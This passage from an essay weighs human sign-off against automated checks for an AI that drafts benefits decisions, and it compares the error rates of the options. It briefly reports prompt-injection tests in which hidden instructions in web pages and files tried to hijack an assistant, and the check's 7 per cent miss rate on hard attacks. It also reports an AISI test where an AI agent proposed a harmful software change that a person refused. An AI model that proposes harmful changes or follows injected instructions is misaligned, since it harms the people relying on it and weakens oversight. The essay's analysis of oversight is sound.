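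The evidence for PDIA is encouraging but limited. Andrews's (2013) *Explaining Positive Deviance in Public Sector Reforms in Development* examined thirty reform cases and found that most of the evidence fitted PDIA, though reforms led from above with a ready-made solution could also succeed. GSDRC's *Explaining positive deviance in public sector reforms in development* notes that the study did not compare these cases with less successful reforms. Failed reforms may have used the same methods just as often.

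A more detailed case comes from Mozambique, whose budget system looked better on paper than in practice. In *Making Problem-Driven Governance Possible*, Andrews and Samji (2026) revisit two workshops held there in 2009. At the second workshop, officials from central, provincial and district government anonymously scored the country's financial reforms. The central officials in effect gave the reforms an A, while those who had to carry them out gave a C+. District staff explained that unreliable electricity and poor connections often kept them from using the new finance system.

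Andrews helped run the workshops and was the only person to code the account of them. The paper does not try to establish whether the workshops improved anything. Still, the exercise is easy to copy. The benefits agency could ask its director and its caseworkers to grade the review separately and anonymously. If the director gives it an A and the caseworkers give it a C+, their reasons will show where to look first, though neither grade can replace a measured catch rate.

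Targets also have to be achievable. *Confronting capability traps* (Curtain 2011) summarises related advice to measure how a system performs, set realistic goals and give local staff some freedom in meeting them. Demanding a 67 per cent catch rate at 4.2 minutes a claim would ask too much too soon, so the agency should change the work before it enforces the target.

Quick feedback is less precise. If the agency plants 60 errors before a change and 60 after it, a rise in the catch rate from 15 to 25 per cent could easily be chance. Short trials can reveal large improvements and practical obstacles, but the agency would need several months of planted errors to confirm a small gain.

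### Comparing the repairs

Each repair addresses a different cause, so the agency should choose based on what its tests found. Its reviewers can recognise many errors when they have half an hour and the original documents, but in everyday work they have too little time. They also give way to the AI when its output conflicts with their judgment.

**Lower volume.** Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, which suggests that a shorter queue would help. But doubling the agency's staff would still allow only 8.4 minutes per claim. Checking all 1,000 claims thoroughly would take 500 hours a day, or 72 caseworkers instead of ten.

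**Reviewers could make fewer, larger decisions.** Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, so people may think harder about a decision that covers more. The agency could have a small team read 30 self-employed claims side by side and decide whether the AI may keep handling that type. The team might notice a pattern that ten reviewers would miss if the claims were split among them. But one bad decision would affect every claim of that type until the next review.

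**Independent evidence.** Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, argues that people who approve an AI agent's actions need information that does not come from the agent. This is a consultant's opinion, but the blind-first test supports part of it, because the agency's reviewers found errors when they started from the documents. Independent evidence was not enough on its own, though, since the reviewers then dropped most of their sound objections. The agency could therefore send each disagreement to a colleague who sees both answers without knowing which is the AI's.

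**Practice without the AI.** A monthly day of blind-first work is meant to keep enough skilled people available if the AI fails. The reviewers are 86 per cent accurate without the AI, so lost skill is not yet the main problem, and the practice would do little to raise the present catch rate.

**The power to halt** the AI is real only if someone can do the work while it is off. Ten caseworkers can decide about 140 claims a day without the AI, so the agency could suspend it for a type of claim that makes up no more than 14 per cent of the total. If the agency suspended it for all claims, the backlog would grow by 860 claims a day. The director should know this figure before promising to switch the system off in an emergency.

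**An automated check, with people handling the exceptions.** Suppose a second AI system flags 140 of the 1,000 drafts each day, including 24 of the 30 errors. Caseworkers then decide the flagged claims from the documents. If they perform as they did in the blind-first test, they will correct all 24 errors but wrongly decide about 15 per cent of the 116 claims that the AI got right, adding about 17 errors. With the six errors the check missed, that makes about 23 wrong decisions a day. A colleague could settle the 41 daily disagreements, but this would take another 20 hours a day, or about three more caseworkers.

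**The agency could openly end the human step** by no longer collecting signatures and telling claimants that software decides. Wrong decisions would fall from 41 to 30 a day, and the ten caseworkers could move to appeals or difficult claims. In the EU, the agency would then have to meet the GDPR's conditions for solely automated decisions. Ending the step would also remove the last chance to stop an error before it takes effect.

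The options compare as follows, with "at best" meaning that the colleague who takes a second look is always right.

| Arrangement | Caseworkers | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Present review | 10 | 41 |
| No human step | None, apart from appeals | 30 |
| Present review, with a colleague confirming each override | 10 | 26 at best |
| Automated check, with people deciding 140 flagged claims | 10 | 23 |
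| The same, with a colleague settling each disagreement | 13 | 6 at best |

Confirming overrides is the quickest improvement, because 20 a day at half an hour each takes only ten of the team's 70 hours. The agency would have to check that reviewers did not start approving doubtful drafts to avoid troubling a colleague.

The last two rows depend heavily on how well the automated check picks its 140 claims. If it picked them at random, they would contain only about four errors, and the caseworkers' own mistakes would bring the total to about 46, which is worse than the present review. Without the colleague, the arrangement beats the AI alone only if the flagged claims include at least 19 of the 30 errors. The agency can measure how well the check picks claims by planting errors before it runs and counting how many reach a person.

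### Should automated checks replace people?

Some companies that build AI agents have begun to drop routine human approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. Its main evidence was the experiment in which the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than testers did.

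Anthropic also commissioned tests of whether hidden instructions in web pages and files could hijack the assistant. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. But this is weak evidence that the check works, because fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, the check missed 7 per cent of a separate set of deliberately difficult attacks by Apollo Research.

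In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, compares reviewers to hospital nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day and to fewer after weeks of false ones. He says people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one and soon a poor one. He prefers "accountability end to end", in which whoever deploys an agent answers for what it does. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log shows that it acted on a particular person's behalf, and automatic limits block destructive actions.

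Some financial regulators have similar doubts. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop.

Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) notes that the company sells services for running AI agents, which customers can use on a larger scale if nobody has to approve each step. But according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon also added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after incidents that cost it orders and revenue. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate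 advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal page.

These two positions can be reconciled because Brandwine objects to people approving a stream of small actions, whereas a senior engineer who examines an important change makes fewer decisions and brings more knowledge to each. Anthropic likewise still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its check also returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. The user then has to make decisions in an unusually difficult session, possibly after weeks without practice.

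Accountability is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't require someone to sign off on every decision. A named director can answer for the system, and a caseworker can explain a decision to a claimant who asks. But the director must be able to change the system and the caseworker must be able to change the decision, or "accountability end to end" only gives the agency someone else to blame.

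Shared failures are a stronger argument against relying on automated checks alone. Suppose the benefits agency's check uses the same model as the AI that drafts its decisions, and both overlook 15 of the 30 daily errors for the same reason. Even if the check catches 80 per cent of the rest, it will flag only 12 errors, well short of the 19 the agency needs. A check from another developer may help, but it could share some weaknesses with the drafting AI, so the agency has to measure how often the two fail together.

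People can also stop something that automated safeguards let through. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a human reviewer refused a harmful software change that an AI agent had proposed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns, however, that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One success can't show how often reviewers stop such changes, but it is a reason to keep people in important decisions until what would replace them has been tested.

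For the benefits agency, the current sign-off is the hardest option to defend, because it occupies ten caseworkers and adds 11 wrong decisions a day. The agency could start by having colleagues confirm overrides, which requires no new software. It could then try the automated check on one type of claim. Caseworkers would decide the flagged claims from the documents before seeing the draft, and would also receive a random sample of unflagged claims. The director should write down in advance what would end the trial, such as fewer than 19 in every 30 planted errors reaching a caseworker. If the trial succeeds, the agency can stop asking for signatures on the unflagged claims, tell those claimants that software made the decision, and explain how to reach a person who can change it.
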